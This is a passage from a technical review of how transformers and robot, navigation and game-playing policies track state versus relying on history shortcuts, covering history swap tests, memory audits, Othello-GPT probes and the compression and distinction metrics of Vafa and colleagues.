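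Predicting more than one token is another possible remedy. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two tokens but used only the first prediction when generating a path. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent. The advantage remained in most tests on branching trees, where the model must choose at every step and the cheat doesn't work. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from blocking the cheat.

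Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer trained with the extra prediction learns to search backward when the arms are very short. The first layer finds the goal, and the second finds the node that leads to it. The extra prediction helps because it trains the first layer directly to find the goal. With only the usual next-token prediction, the first layer's training signal depends on what the second layer has learned.

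Predicting several tokens at once does not always fix the fault. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models predicting four tokens at once failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes, whereas a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), predicting several tokens at once also made models significantly worse at predicting the next token in stories.

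### From small networks to large models

Larger models can solve path problems that GPT-2 Large could not, but they still have trouble finding long solutions without writing out the steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to predict only the first node and varied the number of nodes between the centre and the end of each arm. Counting the end node but not the centre, a small transformer could learn arms of up to three nodes, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could learn arms of up to five. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, could solve arms of up to seven nodes with examples in its prompt and its reasoning turned off. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's table have four nodes by this count, one more than the small transformer could learn.

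The criterion was generous, since a model passed if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of arms. The models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Models trained on arms of five nodes did better than chance on arms of up to eight, while models trained directly on arms of six to eight never did. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the backward search, it learned to solve arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

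These experiments measure how hard the first choice is. The model never predicts the later nodes, so it cannot use the cheat, and the experiments cannot show how often correct earlier text keeps a large model from learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that this could happen with stories, where an author has to plan the ending before writing the beginning, but they did not test it. Frydenlund expects the effect to be much weaker in complex tasks. That seems plausible, because ordinary text mixes many easy problems with hard ones, and mixing short and long arms was enough to make the path task learnable.

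Large models also make mistakes when they have to keep track of a changing state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this with StateBench, a set of problems that resemble small computer programs. In the easier problems, the program sets a variable to a fixed value or overwrites it with another. In the harder ones, it changes a variable based on its current value, as in parity, or swaps the values of two variables. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models tested did well on the easier problems, but their accuracy on the harder ones fell as the sequences grew longer, almost to zero on the hardest.

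Accuracy could fall with length because these models count and then fail on unfamiliar totals, or because they make occasional mistakes that carry over into later steps. A better test of the counting explanation would keep length fixed and vary how many inputs change the state, for example by comparing 100-bit sequences that contain 50 ones with those that contain 90. A model that updates the state one input at a time should do about equally well on both.

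The number sequence offers less direct evidence about large models, because Chen and colleagues trained only small networks and the shortcut is exactly right wherever it applies. A shortcut in driving data or text usually fails in some recorded cases, such as when a traffic light changes, so its effects can show up in held-out data. The sequence is more useful for checking a detection method before using it elsewhere. If a method cannot distinguish a network that uses the last three terms from one that uses $q_{t-4}$, we have little reason to trust it on a robot. Random inputs work well here because the rule still gives a right answer. Randomized camera images or conversations would make no sense, so tests on them need histories that are different but still realistic.

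## Hold the state fixed and change the history

The history swap test, which changes the past but not the present, has two designs that call for opposite results.

In the first design, both histories lead to the same state, as with the coffee-making robot's smooth and clumsy spoonfuls, so a change of action is normally a fault. In the second design, the current scene looks the same but the histories lead to different states, as with the block and the two empty trays, so the action has to change in the right direction.

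| | Action stays the same | Action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both histories lead to the same state | Pass | Fault, unless both actions are right |
| The histories lead to different states | Fault, if the states require different actions | Pass only if each action suits its own history |

A policy that ignores its history passes every test of the first design, so a developer needs the second design to rule out that fault. The second design isn't enough on its own, because a policy that reacts to every detail of its history changes its action in every test.

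### How to run the test

1. Choose the moments to test without looking at how the policy acts there.
2. Build two histories for each moment. To test whether an irrelevant past matters, give one history a detour, a pause or a failed attempt that leaves the state unchanged. To test whether a relevant past matters, change the fact that the policy has to remember.
3. Check that the rest of the policy's input is identical, and drop the pair if it isn't.
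4. Fix the random seed, so that a policy that samples its actions makes the same random draws with both histories.
5. Run the policy with each history, save the actions, and repeat with other seeds.
6. Score each action against the right action for its own history, using a rule chosen in advance.

In board games, it is easy to build different histories that lead to the same state, because different move orders often reach the same position. Vafa and colleagues use such pairs in their metrics. A robot has to reach exactly the same situation in two ways, and comparing two camera images is not enough to confirm that it has. In the experiment with the block and the two trays, Zhang and colleagues compared the images, joint readings, instruction, latest actions, controller state and clocks, and also checked that the simulated physical state was the same.

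A single image may not show how an object is moving. *PACE-WM* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) paired moments when a simulated arm was in nearly the same position but moving in opposite directions. Its planner reached the goal within 25 control steps in 97 per cent of these cases when it received past actions, but a version without any history did so in only 59 per cent. Speed and direction are part of the state, so a tester who matched only the images would mistake a necessary use of history for a fault.

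For language-model agents, the equivalent check compares complete histories, because two identical final replies can follow different earlier messages. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, applies this check to tasks in which an operation returns an unclear reply and has taken effect in one version of the task but not in the other. If the two histories are identical, no agent can tell from them which version it is in, so it has to look up the result before it repeats the operation or moves on.

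Changing the random seed can alter the action more than changing the history does. On a physical robot, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the seed altered the joint angles by 0.067 radians (root mean square), while changing the memory altered them by 0.008. Running the same history twice with the same seed checks the test equipment, since any difference must come from it.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SReWAM*, included this check in a swap test on simulated robot-arm tasks. They continued each episode from the same moment with its own memory, with memory from another episode of the same task, or with no earlier memory. They excluded 29 of the 1,000 episodes chosen in advance because the replayed images didn't match the originals, and did not replace them. The policy succeeded in 78.3 per cent of episodes with the episode's own memory, 76.5 per cent with another episode's memory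 and 77.3 per cent with no earlier memory.

Yu and colleagues did not show that these differences are statistically significant. Even if the differences are real, they are hard to interpret because the test does not specify which action the policy should take with each memory. The other episode's memory may have lowered success because the policy lost useful information, or because it reacted to irrelevant details.

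### From a changed action to the right action

The Counterfactual Memory Audit, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, specifies the right action for each history. They applied it to Mem-0, a policy that stores past observations in a memory bank. In the simulated Put Back task, the robot returns a block to its original tray. In Swap, it exchanges two identical-looking blocks by moving them one at a time among three trays, then presses a button. The main Swap test, "later Swap", takes place after the robot has lifted a block but before it heads for an empty tray.

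They scored the actions in four ways. Sensitivity measures how far apart the two actions are:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{p,r}\; d(a_{p0r},\, a_{p1r}).$$

$a_{p0r}$ and $a_{p1r}$ are the action chunks that the policy produces for pair $p$ and seed $r$ after histories 0 and 1. The distance $d$ is their root-mean-square difference, and $\mathbb{E}_{p,r}$ is the average over pairs and seeds. A positive $S$ shows that the memory affects the actions, but the effect might only be that the robot moves slightly faster towards the same tray.

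Choice measures whether each action heads for the tray that its own history calls for:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{p,r}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Y_0(a_{p0r}) + Y_1(a_{p1r})\,\big].$$

$Y_0$ is +1 if the action moves toward the correct tray after history 0, −1 if it moves toward the other tray, and 0 if the direction is unclear. $Y_1$ is defined the same way for history 1. $F$ is therefore the share of correct choices minus the share of incorrect ones. A policy that always picks the same tray is correct for one history and incorrect for the other, so its $F$ is zero.

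Physical value measures how much more progress the robot makes towards the correct tray with the matching memory than with the other memory. A pair counts as fully reliable only if the policy chooses correctly after both histories with every seed.

| | Put Back | Later Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 64 | 24 |
| Seeds per history | 3 | 2 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Sensitivity $S$ | 0.054 | 0.059 |
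| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Choice $F$ | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

Sensitivity was almost the same in the two tasks. But in later Swap, the robot headed for the same tray after both histories in all 24 pairs, so the memory changed how the robot moved but not where it went. Someone who measured only whether the action changed would have concluded that Mem-0 used its memory equally well in both tasks.

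Put Back had a different problem, which its average does not show. The failures were concentrated at one of four target positions. When that position was the right one, the policy chose it only 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 to 97.9 per cent for the others. $F$ and the share of correct choices imply that about 20 per cent of choices were wrong and 7 per cent unclear. If these failures had been independent, about 10 of the 64 pairs would have passed all six decisions, but because they were concentrated, 20 did. A developer who knew only the average might look for a general weakness in the memory instead of a problem with one location.

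The reliability count also depends on how many seeds the tester uses. A policy that is right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all six decisions right in 74 per cent of pairs. Counts from tests with different numbers of seeds are therefore not directly comparable.

Ordinary success rates did not reveal these failures. Before the audit, Mem-0 completed Put Back in 20 of 20 episodes and Swap in 19 of 20. One reason is that a robot can start towards the wrong tray and correct itself later. For Swap, the policy may also have failed to use its memory because the histories in the 24 constructed pairs were unlike those in ordinary rollouts, where Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the pairs exactly.

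### Detours that should not matter

Zhang and colleagues also applied the first design to 48 Put Back pairs. For each original tray, the robot took one of two mirror-image detours and then returned to the same situation. The policy chose correctly 75.3 per cent of the time after one detour and 75.7 per cent after the other.

A small or noisy test can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference would have been weak evidence that none existed. The researchers therefore decided in advance to tolerate a difference of up to 10 percentage points in correct choices. The detour passed because the entire 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay within that margin. Physical value also passed, using its own margin.

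This result covers only the two detours tested. Both produced the same number of memory updates, so the test could not detect a policy that relies on elapsed time. To catch the coffee-making robot that stops at step 200, one history would have to be longer than the other, for example because the robot paused. If the policy receives a clock reading, that reading has to differ between the histories too, since it is the suspected surrogate.

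### Changing the memory of a running robot

In another experiment, the memory did determine where the robot went. Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory partway through ordinary Put Back episodes and let the robot continue, using Mem-0 and a second policy, BridgeVLA++. When they rebuilt the robot's own memory, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47 of 48. When they inserted memory from an episode with the opposite target, each policy failed in all 48 of its continuations because it went to the target from the inserted memory.

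Early in the task, Mem-0's next action chunk didn't clearly favour either target in any of the tests, but the robot later went to the target in its memory every time. A tester who scored only that early chunk would have wrongly concluded that the policy ignored its memory.

The same method can show which part of a memory matters. Mem-0 keeps a 4,096-byte record, which the paper calls an anchor, alongside its 30 most recent observations. The robot completed the Swap task in 26 of 36 episodes without a fault, but in only 6 after a simulated fault erased the memory bank. Restoring only the original anchor raised this to 20, the same as rebuilding the whole bank.

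The results were much worse on a physical robot with two arms. Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for this robot and tested eight pairs of histories, with 32 runs per task. In Put Back, the robot chose the right target in six runs and the wrong one in six, and made no clear choice in 19. It finished moving the block in nine runs, five of them to the wrong target. In a second task, where it had to select an object based on an earlier event, it chose correctly in eight runs. The robot did not choose correctly in all four runs of any pair in either task.

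These figures are weaker evidence about memory than the simulated ones. In more than half of the runs the robot never made a choice, which could reflect poor general control. Runs repeated from the same starting actions didn't reliably go in the same direction, and the operators who labelled the outcomes were not blinded.

### Navigation policies that leave the route

*MOON* (2026) reports a larger experiment on four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Each policy receives the directions, the current camera image and a history of earlier images. It can move forward by 25 centimetres, turn by 15 degrees or stop. When a policy strayed more than two metres from the route, the researchers continued the episode from its next decision twice, once with the history intact and once with it cleared. They kept the position, directions, current image and number of remaining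 steps the same. They also ran this comparison from the midpoints of episodes in which the policy never strayed.

| Where the test began | Number of states | Success with history | Success with history cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 1,465 | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Just after leaving it | 915 | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| At least ten steps later | 779 | 13.1% | 26.3% |

Clearing the history helped all four policies just after they left the route and harmed all four on the route. The harm is unsurprising, because the current image alone often doesn't show how far through the directions the policy has got. The benefit is harder to explain, because removing only the images from the wrong part of the building, which might mislead the policy, raised success at the later states from 13.1 to just 16.3 per cent.

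To find out what else in the history lowered success, the researchers replaced the history in several ways at the same 779 states. The table shows how far success with each replacement fell short of success with the history cleared.

| History the policy received | Percentage points below clearing |
|---|---|
| Its full history | 13.2 |
| Its full history in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| A full history from another building | 12.5 |
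| Its history up to the deviation | 10.0 |
| Copies of the current image, same length | 8.7 |
| Random noise, same length | 7.7 |
| Its last two steps | 3.5 |
| Four steps from another building | 1.4 |

Shuffled and foreign histories were almost as harmful as the real one, and even noise did more than half as much harm. Short histories did much less. Once a policy has left the route, the presence and length of the history therefore seem to matter more than its content. Content does matter on the route, where shuffling the history lowered success by 5 to 11 points and using a foreign one lowered it by 6 to 20, depending on the policy.

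Shuffled and foreign histories barely helped, which also suggests that changing the policy's input isn't enough by itself. This matters because the researchers selected states where the policy had just made a mistake with its existing history, so any change to the input might have helped by breaking the pattern.

The policies' movements suggest how the history makes them perform worse. The researchers recorded how often a policy's next decision contained no turn in states where it had just moved forward. They compared this rate with that of a program that computes the shortest path to the goal.

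| | On the route | Just after leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path program | 31.0% | 1.9% |
| Policies with their history | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| Policies with shuffled history | 50.4% | 51.7% |
| Policies with history from another building | 51.3% | 45.5% |
| Policies with history cleared | 20.4% | 10.9% |

After a deviation, the right decision almost always includes a turn, but the policies with history continued without one about as often as they did on the route. The paper calls this "behavioral inertia". It resembles the copycat policy at the traffic light, except that the specific past actions seem to matter little. The researchers suggest that a long history has become the surrogate, because long histories in the training data came with the actions of an expert who was on the route. They have not tested this by training policies on data without that correlation.

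Two of the four policies always sample a fixed number of past images, so a longer history spreads those images over more time instead of adding more. Shuffling the history changed the pooled figures little, partly because it had opposite effects on two of the policies. Just after a deviation, it reduced the share of decisions without a turn from 68.7 to 48.4 per cent for NaVILA but raised it from 52.1 to 73.0 per cent for Uni-NaVid.

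### Edited histories can be unfamiliar too

Clearing or replacing a history can give the policy an input that never occurred in training. Its behaviour may then change because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not it had learned a shortcut. In the navigation experiment, a cleared history looks like the beginning of an episode, so a policy partway along the route could start following the directions from the first sentence again. The loss of 27.7 points may therefore overstate the value of the information in the history.

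A history taken from another episode avoids part of this problem. *StreamFlow* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video, replaces each sample's memory with another sample's. The model still receives the same amount of memory, but the memory no longer matches the current video. The scene may then change abruptly between the substituted history and the present, which can be a problem too.

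The MOON researchers tested whether such a break could explain their results. They removed the most recent part of the history, leaving a gap of 11 or 21 steps before the current image. Success was still 9 to 27 points higher than with no history, depending on the policy and the gap. A break in time therefore doesn't make a history useless, although they checked this only for states on the route.

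*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can respond sensibly to edited histories without having trained on any. The policy receives up to a minute of past video in most tasks. In one task, blocks disappear under covers, and the robot has to find the red block. When the researchers inserted video of the red block going under a different cover, the policy chose that cover. When the inserted video showed the same cover as before, the choice didn't change. In a counting task, hiding one completed pick-up lowered the policy's count by one, while hiding a similar stretch of video without a pick-up had no effect.

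These tests are convincing because the matched edits disturb the video in a similar way without changing the fact that matters. A policy reacting only to the editing itself would probably have responded to both kinds of edit. However, the main text describes individual cases and doesn't give how often each edit worked.

The result of a swap test can also depend on the quality of the current image. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) compares robot policies when the current image is intact and when it is black, so that only the previous image is available. The researchers swap the network's internal activations that represent the previous image and measure how far the action shifts, after correcting for noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, this work found that the stored history affected actions mainly when the current image was degraded. A policy that passes a swap test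 with a clear view may therefore still depend on irrelevant history in fog or when something blocks the camera.

The change in average success can also understate how many outcomes an edit changes. Just after a deviation, clearing the history turned 195 of 790 failures into successes, but it also turned 58 of 125 successes into failures. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points, while the outcome changed in 28 per cent of states. A developer who wants to use clearing as a repair therefore needs to know when to apply it.

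### Clear the history when the policy is lost

The repair in *MOON* adds both a classifier that detects when an existing navigation policy is lost and a second policy that then takes over. Together they add less than 1 per cent to the existing policy's parameters. The existing policy, which was not one of the four in the earlier tests, stays unchanged.

The classifier receives the directions, a sample of the images so far, and the policy's recent and upcoming actions, but not the correct route. During training, a state counted as lost if the policy was more than two metres off the route and stayed off it for at least half of the checks over the next 15 steps, so brief detours didn't count. In use, the classifier averages its score over the last three decisions and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

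Clearing the history while the agent is on the route is harmful, so the researchers set the threshold using episodes that the original policy had completed. They took the highest score from each episode and chose a threshold that about 10 per cent of these scores exceeded. In new buildings, false alarms occurred in 13.0 per cent of the episodes that the original policy completed.

An alarm clears the history, keeps the directions and current image, and hands control to the recovery policy for the rest of the episode. The researchers trained this policy by reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts from each training state, always starting with a cleared history, and was rewarded for reaching the goal, with more reward for shorter paths. Earlier tests gave them reason to expect this to work. When they sampled eight continuations from states where the usual one had failed, at least one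 succeeded in 61.6 per cent of states with the history cleared, compared with 30.3 per cent with it intact.

The table gives success rates on the 1,839 test episodes of R2R-CE, a standard navigation benchmark.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.8% |
| Clear at random moments | 58.2% |
| Clear at an alarm | 65.6% |
| Switch to the recovery policy at an alarm, keep the history | 67.4% |
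| Clear and switch at an alarm | 69.0% |
| Clear and switch at the true moment of deviation | 71.2% |

The full system succeeded in 164 episodes that the original policy failed, and failed in 68 that the original policy completed. On a second benchmark, RxR-CE, it raised the success rate from 64.9 to 70.9 per cent. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that performed best on the test episodes, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it is. However, all four thresholds they tried on R2R-CE gave a success rate of at least 66.9 per cent.

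Clearing the history at random moments made the original policy worse, so the benefit of clearing depends on its timing. But most of the gain came from the recovery policy. With that policy in control, clearing the history added only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. A policy trained to recover seems to handle an intact history much better than the four original policies did.

Missed and late detections limit further improvement. The classifier raised an alarm in 56.3 per cent of the episodes that the original policy failed, typically about 13 steps after the policy had left the route. A trigger based on the true route would have caught 76.3 per cent, but the true route isn't available when the policy is deployed.

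## Test whether a model trained on moves keeps track of the state

Clearing a navigation policy's history still leaves it with the current camera image, but many chess and Othello models receive only a list of moves. Researchers disagree about how these models work out the position. On one view, a model computes a usable state, such as the contents of every square, and derives the legal moves from it. On the other, it combines many local rules about the list, each of which holds in most games. In Othello, for example, each square can be played only once, so a model can rule out every square already in the list without tracking any disc's colour.

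### Evidence that models compute the board

Toshniwal and colleagues used chess notation to test whether a model tracks the board. They wrote each move as its starting square followed by its ending square, so if the input ends with the starting square f1, the model's next token shows where it would move the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop and the model predicts g1, it has either lost track of the piece or not learned how bishops move. In some training runs, they inserted a letter for the type of piece before randomly chosen moves. At test time, they could then enter "N" for knight and see where the model predicted a knight to be.

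The test used positions 51 to 100 moves into games that the model had not seen. After training on 200,000 games, the model always located a piece of the type that the player was about to move, and it located other types of piece 99.6 per cent of the time. It chose a legal destination 97.7 per cent of the time for the piece that the player moved, but only 91.9 per cent of the time for other movable pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this gap to the training data, which contain sensible moves rather than all legal ones.

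As the first section described, accuracy fell when the researchers limited the model's attention to the latest 50 tokens. It fell from 74.0 to 69.5 per cent for the model trained on only 15,000 games. The loss reported for 200,000 games is smaller, but it may be a copying error, because every figure in that row matches the row for a different model. Both views predict a loss, because a model also needs the early moves to apply rules about the whole list.

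Stronger evidence comes from Othello, which is played on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change distant squares, and the list of moves does not record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, and the second version's 5.17 per cent. To check for memorisation, they removed from the random training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The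 error rate on ordinary test games, which included that opening, was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that used the model's internal activations to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, was wrong for at least 20.4 per cent of squares. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong for only 1.7 per cent at the seventh of the eight layers. The same kind of probe was wrong for at least 25.4 per cent on an untrained network, so the low error on the trained model can't be explained by the probe computing the board from the moves by itself.

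The linear probe did badly partly because its labels were fixed colours, black and white. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), who showed that fixed colours are harder for a probe to learn than labels that depend on whose turn it is. The model predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc belongs to the current player is more useful for prediction than whether it is black or white.

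Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes found. They changed the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12.

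In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best evidence for the first view, because the model cannot have learned special rules for histories that lead to these boards when no such histories exist.

### Evidence for local rules

Evidence for the second view also comes from Othello-GPT. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 investigation by jylin04 and others, who examined the computations inside an Othello model and described them as a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game. Balogh and Jelasity cite the same investigation as evidence that the model's representation of the game is fragmented.

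Some details in the results of Li and colleagues fit this description. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had last changed some time ago, but not too long ago. The time since a square last changed is part of the history, not the state, so a model that simply maintained a board would not need to represent old and new discs differently. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's colour at one layer and the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit at the later layers to make it last. The network therefore seems to compute the disc's colour from the moves more than once.

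A transformer also has little need to keep a running record of the board. It can look back at the whole list of moves before every prediction and work out the legal moves from that, computing only as much of the position as the next move requires.

However, the two views overlap, because a set of local rules that gives the right colour for every square after every legal game is one way of computing the board. The later layers could then use this board as the interventions suggest. How far someone can rely on the model depends mainly on how well the rules work for games unlike those in the training data.

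### Two orders of moves that reach one position

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues proposed metrics that test whether a model keeps track of the state without looking inside the model. The metrics use the first section's definition of a state by equivalent histories. Compression measures whether the model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and distinction measures whether it separates histories that lead to different states. These match the two designs of the history swap test, except that they compare whole continuations instead of only the next action.

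Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and two rows until it is full. The move orders 1, 2 and 2, 1 both put one disc in each of the first two columns. After either order, any column is a legal next move, but the continuation 1, 1 is illegal because column 1 has room for only one more disc. If a model accepts this continuation after 2, 1 but rejects it after 1, 2, it has failed to treat the two positions as the same. A test of only the next move could miss this error.

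Column 1 has room after the history 1, 2 but is full after 1, 1, so the single move 1 distinguishes the two histories. The continuation 3, 1 also distinguishes them, because the move to column 3 is legal after both, but the following move to column 1 is legal only after 1, 2.

Let $D$ be the set of all continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. Let $B$ contain the continuations in $D$ that have no shorter beginning in $D$. A hat marks the same sets according to the model. The two distinction scores are then

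$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}.$$

Recall is the share of the true differences that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. When both histories lead to the same state, there are no true differences, so the compression score for the pair is 1 if the model does not distinguish between the histories and 0 otherwise.

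The model from the first section that gives every column equal probability gets a perfect compression score because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the metrics to transformers that predict taxi routes. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The map has 4,580 intersections, and the state is the current intersection together with the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

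The researchers counted a direction as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, they sampled 30 continuations of one history in each pair. The pair failed if any continuation contained a direction that the model rejected after the other history.

| Training routes | Legal next direction | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
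|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-direction figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. All three models look excellent on the two established tests (second and third columns). The new metrics show that the first two models often fail to treat the same intersection and destination as one state. Even the third model fails to do so for half of the states, although it scored 100 per cent on compression when the researchers compared only single next directions.

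The compression test is strict. If the 30 continuations contained 1,500 directions in total and errors were independent, disagreement over about one direction in 2,200 would make half of the pairs fail. The score also counts some reasonable uses of the history as errors. In the data with simulated traffic, earlier turns contain evidence about which streets are slow, so they can help predict the next turn even when the intersection and destination are the same. But they don't help determine which directions are legal, which is what the metric is meant to test.

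The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. For the model trained on random walks, the map had to include streets that run in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

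### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model handles detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's direction with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. They also replaced some of the moves made by the two versions of Othello-GPT with other legal moves. The table gives the share of routes or games that remained valid to the end.

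| Model | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Taxi, shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | – |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% | – |

The shortest training routes average about 40 tokens. At a detour rate of 1 per cent, roughly two-thirds of routes of that length would contain no detour, and the model completed 69 per cent of its routes. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to stop the model from completing a route.

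A taxi one block off its planned route is in an ordinary state, since another ride could have started from that intersection. Its history is unusual, though, because the taxi briefly turned off the route to its destination. The failures therefore suggest that these models depend on the kind of history that normally leads to a position.

The model trained on random walks did much better, despite a compression score of 0.50. When the researchers replaced 75 per cent of its directions with the legal ones it rated least likely, it still completed 51 per cent of routes. So a model with an imperfect compression score won't necessarily fail as soon as something unexpected happens.

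The two Othello models differ just as sharply on the metrics. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. The championship model's compression score may partly reflect the players' habits, because the order of their moves can reveal something about their plans, and there are many legal moves that good players rarely make. But these habits can't explain why the model failed after detours, when it only had to make a legal move.

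These results show how much the training data matter, since both versions have the same architecture and training objective. There are far more random games in this case, and they also reach many positions by many routes, so a rule that works only after familiar openings is less useful for predicting their moves.

### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people and three seats. Each puzzle consists of statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible, so different lists of statements can lead to the same state. They asked each model whether a further statement was compatible with the earlier ones, and let it reason before answering.

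GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression score of any model, 0.53. These results show that a model can solve complete puzzles perfectly while giving inconsistent answers about incomplete ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

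### Teach the model something new about the state

The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how a model generalises from a few examples. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. Suppose each Othello board gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the model is trained further on 100 examples. If the model relies on the board, it should predict the same label for two move orders that reach the same board, even if neither was among the examples. Across many such datasets, it should often predict different labels for different boards.

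The researchers repeated this with 100 random datasets. In randomly chosen games, two lists of moves that lead to the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could trivially recognise the board by comparing the sets of moves. To prevent this, the researchers built the test from 210 openings of ten moves that all reach one board, together with the earlier positions in those openings.

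The table compares a transformer trained on Othello moves with one that had no previous training. The first two scores range from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1. The last three rows come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained the models on simple questions about the board.

| Test | No previous training | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
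| Different labels for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on moves did not make the transformer more likely to treat the same board alike, and it made the model worse at telling different boards apart. But the training helped it considerably with the three questions, which supports the first view. The model had evidently learned something useful about the discs, even though it didn't treat the whole board as a unit.

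Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model groups boards by their legal next moves. The score for separating two different boards was 0.458 when they allowed the same moves, compared with 0.625 when the legal moves differed. Four other types of network showed the same pattern. The researchers also trained a model to write out the board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

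This grouping is coarser than the state, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. A model trained only to predict the next move can still do well using this grouping if it rereads the full list of moves before each prediction.

The same paper applies the method to planets. A transformer learned to predict orbits from ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions. The state here consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. For five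 samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance.

A planet's path reveals very little about its own mass, so the researchers helped the model predict the force by giving it two known forces from each solar system in the test. A simple method given the same data and the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The transformer had therefore learned to continue orbits, but not a representation from which it could easily derive the force.

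The inductive bias probe measures what a model learns from new examples, which may differ from how it predicts moves. Further training changes the network, and 100 examples may not be enough to make it use information it already has. A low score is therefore evidence that the model lacks a representation of the state that it can readily reuse, but it doesn't show that the model didn't use the board in its original predictions.

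### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

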